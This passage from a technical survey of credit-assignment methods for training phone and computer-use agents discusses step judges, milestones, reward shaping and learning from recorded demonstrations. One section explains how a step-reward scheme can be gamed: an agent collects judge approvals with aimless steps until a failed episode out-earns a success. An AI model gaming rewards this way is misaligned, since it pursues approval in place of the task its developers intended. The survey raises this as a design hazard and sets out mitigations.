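GraphGPO also reached 87.0% on the image version of Sokoban, compared with 76.9% for GiGPO in the same comparison. However, Feng and colleagues had reported 81.0% for GiGPO with $F=1$, so GraphGPO's lead over GiGPO's best result is six points, not ten. Sokoban suits GraphGPO unusually well because its moves are deterministic and the image shows the entire state.

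GraphGPO's theoretical guarantees assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which isn't always true of software. The distance also reflects the best route found in any rollout, regardless of how often the agent manages to follow it. A shortcut that worked once in ten attempts therefore looks better than a route one step longer that worked nine times in ten. False matches between states are also more harmful in GraphGPO than in GiGPO, where they would mainly make a baseline less accurate. For example, a document can look the same before and after the agent saves it. If GraphGPO merges the two states, the map shows a nonexistent route to success from the unsaved document, and training rewards the agent for heading to that state.

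*Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* tests looser matching by inserting random adverts into WebShop pages. It compares exact text matching with a version that merges two pages if their embeddings (numerical summaries of their content) are more than 95% similar. With up to two adverts and a 60% chance of inserting them, exact matching scored 74.2% and embedding matching 78.3%, nearly the same as without adverts. This is encouraging, but many pages had no adverts and could still be matched exactly, whereas a phone's clock affects every screenshot. The test also used text, so it doesn't show whether screenshot embeddings would match despite an advert but differ when a small switch changes.

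### Learning what each action does

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TAPO*, make use of the fact that a rollout records what happened after every action, whether or not the task succeeded. Their method, TAPO (Transition-Aware Policy Optimization), does not estimate credit at all. It leaves the advantages of GRPO or GiGPO unchanged and adds a second kind of training, in which the model sees an observation and an action and has to predict the next observation:

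$$\mathcal L_{\text{TS}}=-\mathbb E\big[\log p_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\big].$$

In the dark-mode example, even C's failed rollout would teach the model that opening Network leads to network settings. An agent that has learned this has less reason to open Network when the task concerns the display, so it may rely less on credit assignment to avoid the mistake.

The best results on WebShop came from adding one such update after every four ordinary ones. This improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 56.8% to 66.2% when it was trained with GRPO, and from 67.4% to 71.7% with GiGPO. GRPO with prediction came close to GiGPO without it, even though every step in a rollout still shared one advantage. On ALFWorld, GRPO with prediction reached only 76.4%, against 86.7% for GiGPO, perhaps because rollouts there are longer and revisit the same states more often. The baseline figures match those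 Feng and colleagues published, so slight differences in set-up may account for part of the gains.

Predicting observations only at the start of training was less effective. Stopping after 20 updates gave 59.1%, and stopping after 40 gave 61.8%. The extra training also slightly reduced accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems, to 56.5%, compared with 57.9% after GRPO alone and 59.1% before either kind of training.

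Li and colleagues tested TAPO only on text, where a language model can write the next observation. Most screen agents can read images but can't produce them, so they would need a different prediction target. They could predict a written description of the next screen, but a person or a model would have to write the descriptions used for training. Predicting only whether the screen will change, as in Digi-Q, takes much less work but is less informative.

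## Training a judge to score intermediate steps

GiGPO and GraphGPO can separate good actions from bad ones only after at least one rollout has succeeded. A judge can do so earlier because it uses knowledge from outside the rollouts. The judge is a second model, usually called a process reward model (PRM), that scores individual steps. It may be trained on human labels, or it may be a general vision-language model that has already learned where to find a phone's display settings. In rollout D, it can give high scores to the two steps that led to the Display screen and a low score to the change of font size, even if the agent has never managed to turn on dark mode. In rollout B, it can give the detour a low score even though the rollout succeeded.

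Scoring steps with a judge is most useful on hard tasks, where GRPO gets no learning signal from many groups because every rollout in them fails. The judge can still rank the steps in these groups. It also doesn't require repeated screens or restored checkpoints, so it can score recordings from live websites that can't be reset.

Judges differ in what they estimate. A judge may decide whether an action was right for the current screen, how close the agent now is to the goal, or whether the agent has reached a particular checkpoint, or milestone. These can come apart, as rollout B shows. The progress column gives the share of the shortest route, three steps long, that the agent no longer has to cover:

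| Step in rollout B | Correct action? | Progress afterwards | Milestone reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| open Settings | yes | 1/3 | yes |
| open Network | no | 0 | no |
| go back | yes | 1/3 | no |
| open Display | yes | 2/3 | yes |
| tap the dark-mode toggle | yes | 1 | yes |

"Go back" is the right action on the Network screen and corrects an earlier mistake, but it reaches no milestone. A trainer who rewards only milestones therefore gives no extra credit for such corrections.

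### Labelling actions as right or wrong

*GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge of correctness on 52,000 human-labeled steps. Half came from agents working through whole tasks in AndroidWorld, which supplied the kinds of screens that agents reach late in a task or after a mistake. The other half started from single screens in AndroidControl, a large collection of recorded phone tasks that covers many more apps. Annotators marked whether each action helped or hindered the task, or chose "unsure", and the researchers discarded the unsure steps. GPT-4o then wrote an explanation for each label.

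Chen and colleagues also tried having GPT-4o supply the labels. Experts checked 100 labels from each source and found that GPT-4o was right 86% of the time with a basic prompt and 92% with an improved one, compared with 98% for the human annotators.

The judge started as a copy of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which was also the agent. It receives the instruction $I$, the current screenshot $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, writes a short rationale, and outputs "True" or "False". The reward for the step is

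$$r_t=w_p\,R_{\text{judge}}(I,s_t,a_t)+w_f\,R_{\text{format}}(a_t),$$

where the format term penalises actions that the software cannot parse, and $w_p$ and $w_f$ are fixed weights. PPO combines these rewards over the episode through GAE, with a critic that starts from the judge's own parameters. The formula has no term for the final outcome. Training teaches the agent to collect approvals, and the agent completes more tasks only to the extent that approved steps lead to success.

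| | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B before training | 32.8% |
| ARPO, with outcome rewards | 37.0% |
| PPO, with outcome rewards | 37.0% |
| PPO, with the judge's rewards | 40.5% |
| No training, judge picks the best of three proposed actions | 37.9% |

The 7.7-point gain over the untrained agent amounts to nine of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, and the lead over outcome rewards is four tasks. The comparison also favors the judge, because half of its human labels came from AndroidWorld and the agents trained on outcomes did not have that information. The result therefore shows that human labels can improve training when a developer can afford them, but it does not show that step rewards work better than outcome rewards given the same data.

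A judge can also choose the agent's actions, as the last row of the table shows. At each step the agent proposes three actions, and the phone carries out the one the judge rates highest. This gave about two-thirds of the gain from training, but the judge has to keep running at every step whenever the agent is used. In a separate test of this kind, a judge trained on human labels reached 36.2%, while judges trained on GPT-4o's labels reached 33.6% and 34.4%, so the better labels helped by only two or three tasks.

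### Scoring several actions on one screen

*PRO-CUA* also judges whether actions are correct, but it compares several possible actions on the same screen. Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the current agent attempts 256 tasks on live websites, and the trainer saves the situations the agent encounters. It saves them only from episodes that the agent chose to end within 20 steps, whether or not its answer was right. This removes many episodes in which the agent got stuck on one page.

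The second stage uses saved situations instead of the websites. For each situation, the agent proposes several new actions, each with its own reasoning. The judge receives the instruction, the earlier actions, and a screenshot with the proposed target marked in red. The agent doesn't carry out the action, so the judge has to predict its effect. Under its prompt, the judge must reject an action that targets the wrong element, repeats earlier work, fails to advance the task, or is strictly worse than an available alternative. Approved actions get a reward of 1 and rejected ones get 0. GRPO's usual formula then compares the proposals for that one situation instead of whole rollouts.

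Suppose the agent proposes eight actions on the Settings screen. Six open Display and two open Network, and the judge approves only the Display actions. Each Display action gets $+0.58$ and each Network action gets $-1.73$, regardless of how the original episode ended. If the judge approves all eight or rejects all eight, the agent learns nothing from that screen.

Digi-Q and Android Coach also score actions that the agent has not carried out, but they must first train a Q-function. *PRO-CUA* prompts existing models to act as judges, without further training. The table compares it with filtered cloning and with rule-based step rewards, which credit a proposed action if it matches the one the agent took in one of its own successful episodes. The figures are success rates for Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 decided whether each attempt succeeded.

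| | WebVoyager, 4B | WebVoyager, 8B | Mind2Web-Live, 4B | Mind2Web-Live, 8B | Online-Mind2Web, 4B | Online-Mind2Web, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.5% | 25.6% | 18.1% | 20.8% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| Filtered cloning | 29.7% | 31.8% | 26.4% | 23.6% | 23.7% | 26.9% |
| Rule-based step rewards | 34.7% | 33.8% | 27.8% | 25.0% | 29.9% | 26.2% |
| *PRO-CUA* | 42.4% | 43.2% | 34.7% | 30.6% | 28.8% | 28.2% |

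The gains were largest on WebVoyager, the benchmark most similar to the training tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, the judge's rewards did slightly worse than the rules for the smaller model and slightly better for the larger one.

The judge's lead on WebVoyager probably comes mostly from situations in failed episodes, which the rule-based method has to discard because it has no successful action to match. When *PRO-CUA* restricted every method to situations from successful episodes, agents trained on the judge's rewards scored 36.6% or 36.8%, depending on the judge, and agents trained on rule-based rewards scored 34.7%. That lead is about two points, compared with nearly eight in the full experiment.

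Of the two judges in this test, GPT-5-mini approved about half of the proposals and Qwen3-VL-4B approved more than 70%, yet the agents trained with them performed almost equally well. *PRO-CUA* attributes this to GRPO, which uses only the differences in score between proposals for the same situation. This compensates for a judge that is stricter across the board, but if a judge approves a bad action alongside a good one, both still get the same advantage.

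### Estimating progress

Labelling each step right or wrong gives every correct action the same score, whether it finishes the task or closes an advert. *ProgRM* (2025) instead trains a model to predict how much of the task the agent has completed after each step. To avoid human labelling, it finds key steps in recorded trajectories by using the longest common subsequence, the longest list of items that two sequences share in the same order, even if other items come between them.

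Rollouts A and B share three actions in this sense: opening Settings, opening Display and tapping the toggle. B's detour doesn't count because A has no matching actions. In a simple version of the scheme, each shared action adds one-third to the progress label. A's steps get labels of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and B's get 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. D matches only the first two shared actions, so it gets partial credit, with labels of 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. A model trained on labels from many tasks can estimate progress on tasks that have no successful recording.

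This kind of matching has limits. B's label stays at 1/3 on the Network screen, although the agent is further from the goal than it was at Settings. Successful routes may have few steps in common if they go through different menus, and the steps that similar routes share may be unnecessary.

The trainer also has to choose whether to reward the level of progress or only increases in it. If D's agent receives a reward of 2/3 for each step it spends at the Display screen, it accumulates more reward by staying there. Rewarding only increases gives it nothing for waiting.

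### Milestones from earlier successes

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* replaces the model's judgment of each step with a list of checkpoints. After the agent completes a task, the paper's method, ADMIRE, has GPT-4o reduce the successful trajectory to a short list of essential actions. GPT-4o replaces details such as names and dates with placeholders so that the list applies to other versions of the task, and it revises the list when a later success shows a shorter or more effective route.

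During training, a small language model turns the description of each action and the next milestone into vectors and measures their similarity. If this exceeds 0.75, the action counts as reaching the milestone, and the agent moves on to the next one. The agent must reach the milestones in order. On 500 human-labelled pairs, this test was right 81.3% of the time and took 11 seconds, while GPT-4o was right 85.4% of the time and took about 780 seconds. One weakness is that the test compares descriptions of actions without checking the resulting screen.

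ADMIRE treats successes and failures differently. Let $K$ be the number of milestones for the task, $k$ the number reached, and $q_t$ the similarity score if step $t$ reaches a milestone and 0 otherwise. The milestone reward is

$$R_{\text{mil}}(t)=\begin{cases}q_t & \text{if the episode succeeds},\\[2pt] \dfrac{k}{K}+0.5\,q_t & \text{if it fails}.\end{cases}$$

In a success, only the steps that reach milestones earn a bonus, so detours earn less than essential steps. In a failure, every step earns something for the progress made, with more for the steps that made it. The total reward for a step in training epoch $E$ is

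$$R_{\text{total}}(t)=R_{\text{outcome}}+0.5\,R_{\text{format}}(t)+0.3\times0.99^{E}\,R_{\text{mil}}(t),$$

where the outcome is 1 or 0 for every step and the format term is $-1$ for an invalid action. ADMIRE then pools these rewards over all steps of all rollouts of a task, as Lai and colleagues did with plain outcomes.

In the dark-mode example, let the milestones be opening Settings, opening Display and tapping the toggle. Assume that matches are perfect and that the milestone weight is still 0.3. Some of the steps then get these values:

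| Step | Reward | Advantage among A, B, C and D | Advantage if only C and D exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B opens Display | 1.30 | +1.12 | |
| B opens Network | 1.00 | +0.56 | |
| C opens Network | 0.10 | −1.13 | −0.90 |
| D opens Display | 0.35 | −0.66 | +1.88 |
| D changes the font size | 0.20 | −0.94 | +0.21 |

With all four rollouts, the outcome still decides the sign, so training punishes D's correct step and rewards B's wrong turn, though less strongly than the other steps around them. When every rollout fails, D's correct step gets strong positive credit, which GRPO could not provide. But D's mistake also gets a small positive advantage, because its reward reflects how far D had already come. (The table follows the method's pseudocode, which counts milestones up to the current step. The main text counts them over the whole rollout, but the mistake scores above average either way.)

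ADMIRE can't help with a task until the agent has completed it once, because it has no milestones before then. It had milestones for 83.8% of the training tasks after 100 epochs and for 92.7% by the end.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agents did not train on MobileMiniWob++, a set of short tasks inside one simulated app. For the step-judge comparison, GPT-4o received the screens from before and after each action and output yes or no for whether the action had helped.

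| | AndroidWorld, 3B | AndroidWorld, 7B | MobileMiniWob++, 3B | MobileMiniWob++, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1% | 32.8% | 52.1% | 57.6% |
| Outcome rewards | 26.7% | 39.7% | 55.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o as step judge | 27.5% | 36.2% | 54.3% | 58.8% |
| ADMIRE | 31.0% | 44.0% | 57.6% | 61.1% |

On AndroidWorld, the larger model did worse when trained with GPT-4o's step scores than with outcome rewards alone, so adding a judge does not automatically improve training. An epoch also took longer with GPT-4o as judge, at 388 seconds compared with 188 for ADMIRE and 167 for outcome rewards. On AndroidWorld's 21 hardest tasks, the larger model completed four (19.0%) after training with ADMIRE, compared with three (14.3%) before training and two (9.5%) after training on outcomes. Differences of one or two tasks are weak evidence that milestones help most with long tasks.

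Of the parts tested individually, partial credit for failures seems to matter most, since removing the $k/K$ term caused the largest drop in performance. Adding the same term to successes also lowered the scores. Updating the milestones made little difference for the larger model, which averaged 52.6% over the two benchmarks with adaptive milestones and 52.2% with fixed ones written by people. The difference was larger for the smaller model, at 44.3% against 42.0%. The practical advantage of adaptive milestones may be that people don't have to write them.

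When combined with GRPO, ADMIRE also raised a text-only agent's success rate from 50.0% to 57.0% on WebShop and from 75.8% to 78.1% on ALFWorld.

### Judging actions within subgoals

A fixed list of milestones can miss a valid but unanticipated route. A judge that considers one action at a time may misjudge an action whose purpose becomes clear only several steps later. Shang and colleagues try to avoid both problems by waiting until a rollout ends, then dividing it into the subgoals the agent actually pursued. Their critic is Qwen3.6-27B, a general model that they prompt for each stage without further training.

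The critic first reads the instruction and the agent's written reasoning, then divides the rollout into consecutive groups of steps, each serving a single subgoal. For each group, it writes down what the task requires at that point, including any exact values or constraints. It uses these requirements as a reference for scoring, but the agent may take another valid route.

It then scores all the actions in a group together, using the screenshots and what the agent did next. Each action gets one label for whether it worked (completed, partial, failed or uncertain) and another for what it contributed. A fixed table turns the two labels into a number. For an action that worked, the scores are:

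| Contribution | Score |
|---|---|
| Milestone | 1.0 |
| Useful and efficient | 0.8 |
| Useful but inefficient | 0.6 |
| Exploratory | 0.4 |
| Redundant | 0.2 |
| Harmful | 0 |

An action that failed always gets 0, and one that partly worked gets at most 0.4.

The critic next applies the same labels and table to each group, asking whether the agent achieved the subgoal and whether the subgoal helped with the task. It does this in order, so at first it judges a group without knowing the later ones. A final pass revises the group labels in light of the whole rollout. For example, a visit to Network that first seemed to be reasonable exploration may turn out to have been redundant. The process reward for a step is the product of its own score and the revised score of its group:

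$$r_t^{\text{pr}}=r_t^{\text{act}}\times\tilde r_{k(t)}^{\text{group}},$$

where $k(t)$ is the group that contains step $t$.

Suppose the critic divides rollout D into "find the display settings" and "change the appearance". If it labels the first group and both of its actions as completed, useful and efficient, each action gets $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. The font-size change worked but did not help with the task, so it might get 0. Because the scores are multiplied, a well-executed action gets a low score if it serves a useless subgoal, such as C's search for dark mode in the network settings. When Shang and colleagues added the two scores instead, agreement with human judgements of individual steps fell from 81.3% to 76.9%.

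These rewards supplement the outcome. Shang and colleagues standardise them over all the steps in all eight rollouts of a task and add half the result to GRPO's advantage:

$$A_{i,t}=\hat A_i^{\text{out}}+0.5\,\hat A_{i,t}^{\text{pr}}.$$

In a group with equal numbers of successes and failures, every step of a failed rollout starts with a credit of $-1$. A good step in that rollout gets positive credit only if its process reward is more than two standard deviations above average. As with ADMIRE, the outcome usually determines the sign of the credit when results are mixed, and the judge's scores determine it when every rollout fails.

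Shang and colleagues trained and tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B on three applications from OSWorld. They compared their method with outcome-only GRPO and with SeekJudge, another step judge from 2026. They added SeekJudge's scores to the outcome reward in the same way as their own judge's scores. The figures are averages over three test runs.

| | Chrome | Impress (slides) | Calc (spreadsheets) | Overall |
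|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.2% | 32.1% | 7.6% | 22.6% |
| GRPO, outcome only | 37.0% | 41.6% | 12.8% | 30.4% |
| GRPO with SeekJudge | 38.3% | 41.1% | 14.9% | 31.4% |
| GRPO with subgoal scores | 43.4% | 43.3% | 17.0% | 34.5% |

Outcome rewards account for nearly eight of the twelve points gained, and the subgoal scores for the remaining four. This is a cleaner test of step rewards than the one in *GUI-Shepherd*, because the outcome reward is kept and the judge has no human labels from the benchmark. But a 27-billion-parameter model is helping to train a 7-billion-parameter one, so some of the gain may come from transferring the larger model's knowledge of office software.

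### When more approved steps pay more

Rewarding individual steps can change which behaviour gets the most reward. Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 for turning on dark mode and 0.2 for every step that the judge approves. Rollout A gets $1+3\times0.2=1.6$. If the judge approves all five steps of rollout B, B gets 2.0. Rejecting B's wrong turn does not fix this, because B still gets 1.8 from completing the task and from its other four steps, which include correcting the mistake.

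A failed episode can earn an even higher reward. An agent that takes 20 plausible steps and never reaches the toggle earns 4.0, more than twice as much as A. A strict judge would eventually reject the aimless steps, but training rewards the agent for finding steps that the judge keeps approving.

*GUI-Shepherd* is open to this problem because PPO sums the approvals without including the outcome. The guidelines that GPT-4o followed when explaining the labels also counted correcting a previous mistake as a good action. The damage is limited because the same guidelines rejected loops and inefficient steps, and because training episodes ended after 15 steps. Discounting can also help. Duan and colleagues halve the value of a step reward for each step of delay, so even an endless run of approved steps is worth no more than two immediate ones.

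### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add intermediate rewards without changing which policies are optimal. One of their motivating examples was a simulated bicycle whose controller earned rewards for moving towards a goal but lost nothing for moving away, and so learned to ride in circles. Their remedy, potential-based shaping, assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and replaces the reward $r$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

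$$r'=r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The agent gains when it moves to a state with higher potential and pays when it moves back. In the dark-mode task, let the potential be the share of the shortest route already complete. This is 0 on the home screen, 1/3 at Settings, 2/3 at Display and 0 at Network. The potential is also 0 once the episode has ended, however it ended. Without discounting, the four rollouts earn:

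| Rollout | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (success) | +1/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 | | | 1 |
| B (success) | +1/3 | −1/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 | 1 |
| C (failure) | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (failure) | +1/3 | +1/3 | −2/3 | | | 0 |

B's detour costs exactly what the correction earns back, and D loses its partial credit at the step where it goes wrong. The totals equal the original outcomes. Over the rest of an episode that ends at time $T$, the extra rewards add up to

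$$\sum_{j=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{\,j-t}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{j+1})-\Phi(s_j)\big)=\gamma^{\,T-t}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_t),$$

because all the potentials in between cancel. If $\Phi(s_T)=0$, only $-\Phi(s_t)$ remains. This is the same for every action the agent could take from $s_t$, so every Q-value in that state falls by the same amount and the advantages stay as they were.

The result holds only if the potential is a fixed, bounded function of the state and the shaping uses the same discount as the return. The state must also contain everything that affects what happens next. A single screenshot doesn't, but the potential can depend on the agent's full history instead. Without discounting, episodes must end and the final potential must be zero. If D kept the potential of the Display screen when it stopped, it would earn 2/3 despite failing.

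Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if an added reward does not have this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which it makes the wrong policy optimal. Other step rewards may still work in practice, but their safety depends on the task.

The guarantee limits what shaping can contribute. In ordinary GRPO, which gives every step its rollout's total reward, potential-based rewards have no effect. All the rollouts start from the same state, so their totals shift by the same $-\Phi(s_0)$, and subtracting the group mean removes it. If the trainer scores each step by the rewards that follow it, the potential acts as a baseline. Shaping can separate B's wrong turn from the later success only when the trainer gives more weight to nearby rewards, as GAE does with a low $\lambda$. A bad estimate of progress can then bias the update, as a bad critic can.

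None of *GUI-Shepherd*, *PRO-CUA*, ADMIRE and the subgoal method meets the conditions. *GUI-Shepherd* rewards approved steps and never subtracts that reward later. ADMIRE does the same with milestones, and its reward for a step depends on whether the episode later succeeds, so it can't be written as a function of the current state or history. Shang and colleagues also use later steps to score earlier ones. A progress model like *ProgRM* could satisfy the conditions if the trainer froze it, rewarded only discounted changes in its estimate and set the final potential to zero.

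ADMIRE, *PRO-CUA* and the subgoal method do not add up step scores over an episode. Each score affects only the step that earned it, so a high score later in the episode does not raise the reward for an earlier detour, and the agent has less reason to add unnecessary steps. ADMIRE also reduces the weight of its milestones from 0.3 to about 0.04 by epoch 200, which moves the reward closer to the outcome alone, but removing this decay did not lower ADMIRE's scores. *PRO-CUA* has no outcome term, so its training leads to the best policy only if the judge gives the highest scores to the actions that make success most likely.

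## Taking step-level signals from recorded episodes

A recording of an expert completing the task gives the trainer firmer evidence than a judge's score, which is an opinion about an action. Each step of the recording shows an action that worked.

Live practice is slow, and on a hard task every rollout may fail. With a recorded success, the agent can earn a reward at each step of a task it has never completed, without a running phone. Experts can also record tasks in commercial apps that a trainer can't reset. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Experience-driven Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning for GUI Agents* that building and checking simulated environments for new tasks can take more work than collecting good recordings by hand. DigiRL's offline phase also used stored episodes, but they were the agent's own attempts, so DigiRL had to work out which steps were good.

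### Rewarding a match with the expert

Single-step reinforcement learning trains the model on each recorded screen separately. The trainer shows the model the instruction, the screenshot and the expert's earlier actions, and the model proposes several next actions. The trainer then compares these proposals, rewarding each for matching the expert's next action. *PRO-CUA* also compares several actions for one screen, but it uses a judge to score them.

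Lu and colleagues use the reward

$$r=0.1\,r_{\text{format}}+0.4\,r_{\text{type}}+0.5\,r_{\text{acc}},$$

where each part is 1 or 0 and counts only if the parts before it are 1. The second part checks the type of action, such as a click or a swipe. The third checks the details: a click must land in an enlarged box around the target or close to the expert's click, typed text must roughly match, and a swipe must go in the same direction.

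Suppose the expert opened Display from the Settings screen. The model proposes eight actions, of which five tap Display, two tap Network and one scrolls. Their rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which give advantages of $+0.72$, $-0.80$ and $-2.02$. The model gets a clear signal in favour of Display from a single stored screenshot. (The scroll gets the worst score because it is the wrong type of action, although it would do less harm than opening Network.)

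This method penalizes good actions that the expert didn't choose. On many phones, the agent could also turn on dark mode by swiping down from the top of the screen and using the quick-settings panel. That route may be shorter, but the swipe would earn only 0.1. The agent therefore learns the expert's habits along with the expert's skill, even though a benchmark like AndroidWorld checks the final state and accepts any route to it.

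*Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from this kind of training. Zhang and colleagues rewarded an eight-billion-parameter model for matching the actions of Kimi-K3, a much stronger model. The smaller model's success rate rose from 40.5% to 52.6% on AndroidWorld but fell from 17.9% to 14.5% on MobileWorld, a harder set of phone tasks. They suggest that errors in Kimi-K3's actions may have caused the drop. Punishing valid actions that differed from Kimi-K3's could also have caused it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

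The other fault is that the model always continues from the expert's earlier actions during training, but in use it continues from its own actions and reasoning, including its mistakes. It can therefore become good at choosing the next action when every earlier step was correct and still be poor at completing whole tasks. AgentCPM-GUI-8B, for example, got 69.2% of steps right on recorded AndroidControl tasks but completed only 16.4% of the tasks in AndroidWorld.

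Lu and colleagues measured how well the recorded test predicts real performance. Across six models, accuracy on separate recorded steps explained 47% of the variation in AndroidWorld scores. When each model instead kept its own history and stopped at its first mismatch with the expert, the share of tasks completed explained 93%. The sample is small and includes their own model, but the difference is large.

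### Replaying a recording with the agent's own history

Lu and colleagues propose EMPO (Experience-driven Multi-turn Policy Optimization), which fixes the mismatch in history without a live phone. In this semi-online training, the agent works through a stored episode's screenshots in order but builds up its own history.

The agent sees the first recorded screenshot and writes its reasoning and an action. If the action matches the expert's, the trainer presents the next recorded screenshot, since it shows what the action would have led to. The agent's own reasoning and action go into the history, and the agent continues from there. The trainer runs several such rollouts through each recording.

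If the agent opens Network where the expert opened Display, the recording contains no Network screen to show next. EMPO then replaces the agent's action with the expert's in the history and moves on to the Display screen. The trainer sets a limit on the number of corrections, and the rollout ends at the first mistake past that limit. The corrected step also needs reasoning to go with it. Lu and colleagues tried leaving the reasoning out, having a stronger model write it, and having the agent write it with the expert's action as a hint.

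Earlier steps receive credit for later matches through a discounted sum,

$$R_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t_{\text{end}}}\gamma^{\,k-t}r_k,$$

where $t_{\text{end}}$ is the last step before a correction, or the end of the rollout if no correction follows. The experiments use $\gamma=0.5$. If the agent matches all three steps of a dark-mode recording, opening Settings earns $1+0.5+0.25=1.75$. If it opens Settings and then goes wrong, the same step earns only 1.

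It makes sense to give the two identical taps different rewards, even though the next screenshot comes from the recording either way, because the agent's reasoning can differ and later steps depend on it. In one AndroidWorld task, the agent has to read a receipt in a photo app and type its contents into a file in another app. It can succeed only if it notes the date, item and price while the receipt is on screen, and the discounted sum rewards the step where it does so.

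EMPO compares each step's return with the returns at the same step of the other rollouts, then adds an advantage for the whole rollout, as GiGPO does. EMPO's rollouts all follow the same recording, so they share screens automatically, whereas GiGPO has difficulty finding repeated screens.

The table compares training methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The two reinforcement learning methods used the same 1,000 recorded phone tasks, while imitation used about 5,000. "Steps matched" is accuracy on separate recorded steps, and the other columns give success rates in live apps.

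| | Steps matched | Android in the Wild, General | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.7% | 50.5% | 14.9% |
| Imitation | 56.1% | 58.9% | 21.7% |
| Single-step GRPO | 59.0% | 54.6% | 15.7% |
| EMPO | 66.8% | 70.2% | 30.4% |
| Imitation, then EMPO | 68.2% | 74.3% | 34.0% |

Single-step GRPO matched more recorded steps than imitation but completed fewer live tasks, as expected from the mismatch in history. EMPO did much better on both measures. Its total gain over the untrained model is less certain, because Lu and colleagues give that model's AndroidWorld score as 14.9% in this comparison and 22.0% in another.

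Their ablations start from the final agent, which scored 34.0% on AndroidWorld with one correction per rollout and no added reasoning. The score fell to 18.6% without multi-turn rollouts, 21.3% without the step-level advantage, 27.6% without credit from later steps, and 30.0% without corrections. When a stronger model wrote the reasoning for corrected steps, the score was 24.6%, worse than with no corrections. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the stronger model's reasoning style, which differs from the agent's. This result is further evidence that the agent learns best from a history that resembles its own.

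The method also worked on desktop recordings. After training on 1,000 of them, the model scored 17.1% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 10.9% after single-step GRPO and 2.3% before training. But the skills did not carry over between devices. Desktop training left the AndroidWorld score at 15.9%, and phone training raised the OSWorld-Verified score only to 4.1%.

EMPO doesn't account for valid alternatives to the expert's action. If the agent swipes down to reach quick settings where the expert tapped, the trainer counts a mistake and writes the expert's tap into the history. The recordings were also short, mostly five to nine steps, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that tasks of more than 20 steps remain difficult. In their error count for AndroidWorld, training removed 41 failures on easy tasks and only two on hard ones.

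### Dividing a trajectory's score among its steps

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLAR-RL*, put more emphasis on how far the agent gets through a recording. They sample eight responses at each recorded step, then join the first response from every step into one candidate trajectory, the second responses into another, and so on. They cut each trajectory at its first invalid action, which they find by comparing each action with the expert's.

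Each trajectory gets the score

$$R_{\text{traj}}=\frac1T\sum_t s_t+\frac{T}{N_{\text{ref}}}+\mathbb I(\text{success}),$$

where $s_t$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely step $t$ matches the expert's action, $T$ is the trajectory's length and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the expert's. The three terms reward accuracy, distance covered and completion.

The trainer then divides a total based on this score among the steps. An invalid step gets a penalty, and the valid steps before it get whatever rewards are needed to reach the total. For the three-step dark-mode recording, this example uses the score itself as the total and ignores an extra penalty for repeated errors. A perfect trajectory scores 3, so each step gets 1. If the agent opens Settings and Display correctly but then changes the font size, the score is 1.67. The mistake gets $-1$, and the two correct steps get 1.33 each. This method rewards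 the correct steps in rollout D and penalizes only the one that failed.

If the agent goes wrong immediately after opening Settings, that single correct step has to make up the whole total. Oddly, it then gets a reward of more than 2, over twice what it gets in a perfect trajectory. SOLAR-RL also assigns the trajectory's score to every step, which works against this effect.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 15,000 recorded trajectories for 60 hours on 32 processors. The trained model completed 33.7% of AndroidWorld tasks, averaged over four runs. UI-Venus-7B also learned from static data and scored 49.1%, but it used nearly four times as many recorded steps. EMPO and SOLAR-RL started from the same base model and reached similar scores. EMPO used far fewer recordings in its reinforcement learning stage, but nobody has compared the two under the same conditions.

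The comparison with GRPO is more informative about credit assignment, because both methods started from the same model and had the same training budget. On recorded tasks of at least 14 steps, SOLAR-RL's step accuracy peaked at about 66%, while GRPO levelled off at 58% to 60%. On tasks of 6 to 13 steps, the figures were about 70% for SOLAR-RL and 67% for GRPO. GRPO's training reward also collapsed after about 600 updates, whereas SOLAR-RL's kept rising. Step accuracy measures agreement with the expert, so it doesn't show how many more long tasks the agent would complete on a real phone.

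### Correcting failures with the agent's own successes

An agent can also supply its own recordings. ARPO keeps old successes and replays them for groups in which every rollout fails. *UI-Voyager* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses a successful rollout to correct specific steps in failed ones.

A four-billion-parameter model first went through three rounds of attempting tasks and imitating its successes, which alone raised its AndroidWorld score from 37% to 73.2%. In the next stage, the agent made several attempts at each task, and the trainer used the shortest successful attempt as the teacher.

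The trainer looks for fork points, where a failed rollout shows the same screen as the teacher's successful rollout but the next screens differ. To compare screenshots, it crops off the status bar and its clock, shrinks the images, converts them to greyscale and computes their structural similarity. It skips stretches where both rollouts move between matching screens, and as it steps through the failed rollout, it never goes back to match an earlier part of the successful one.

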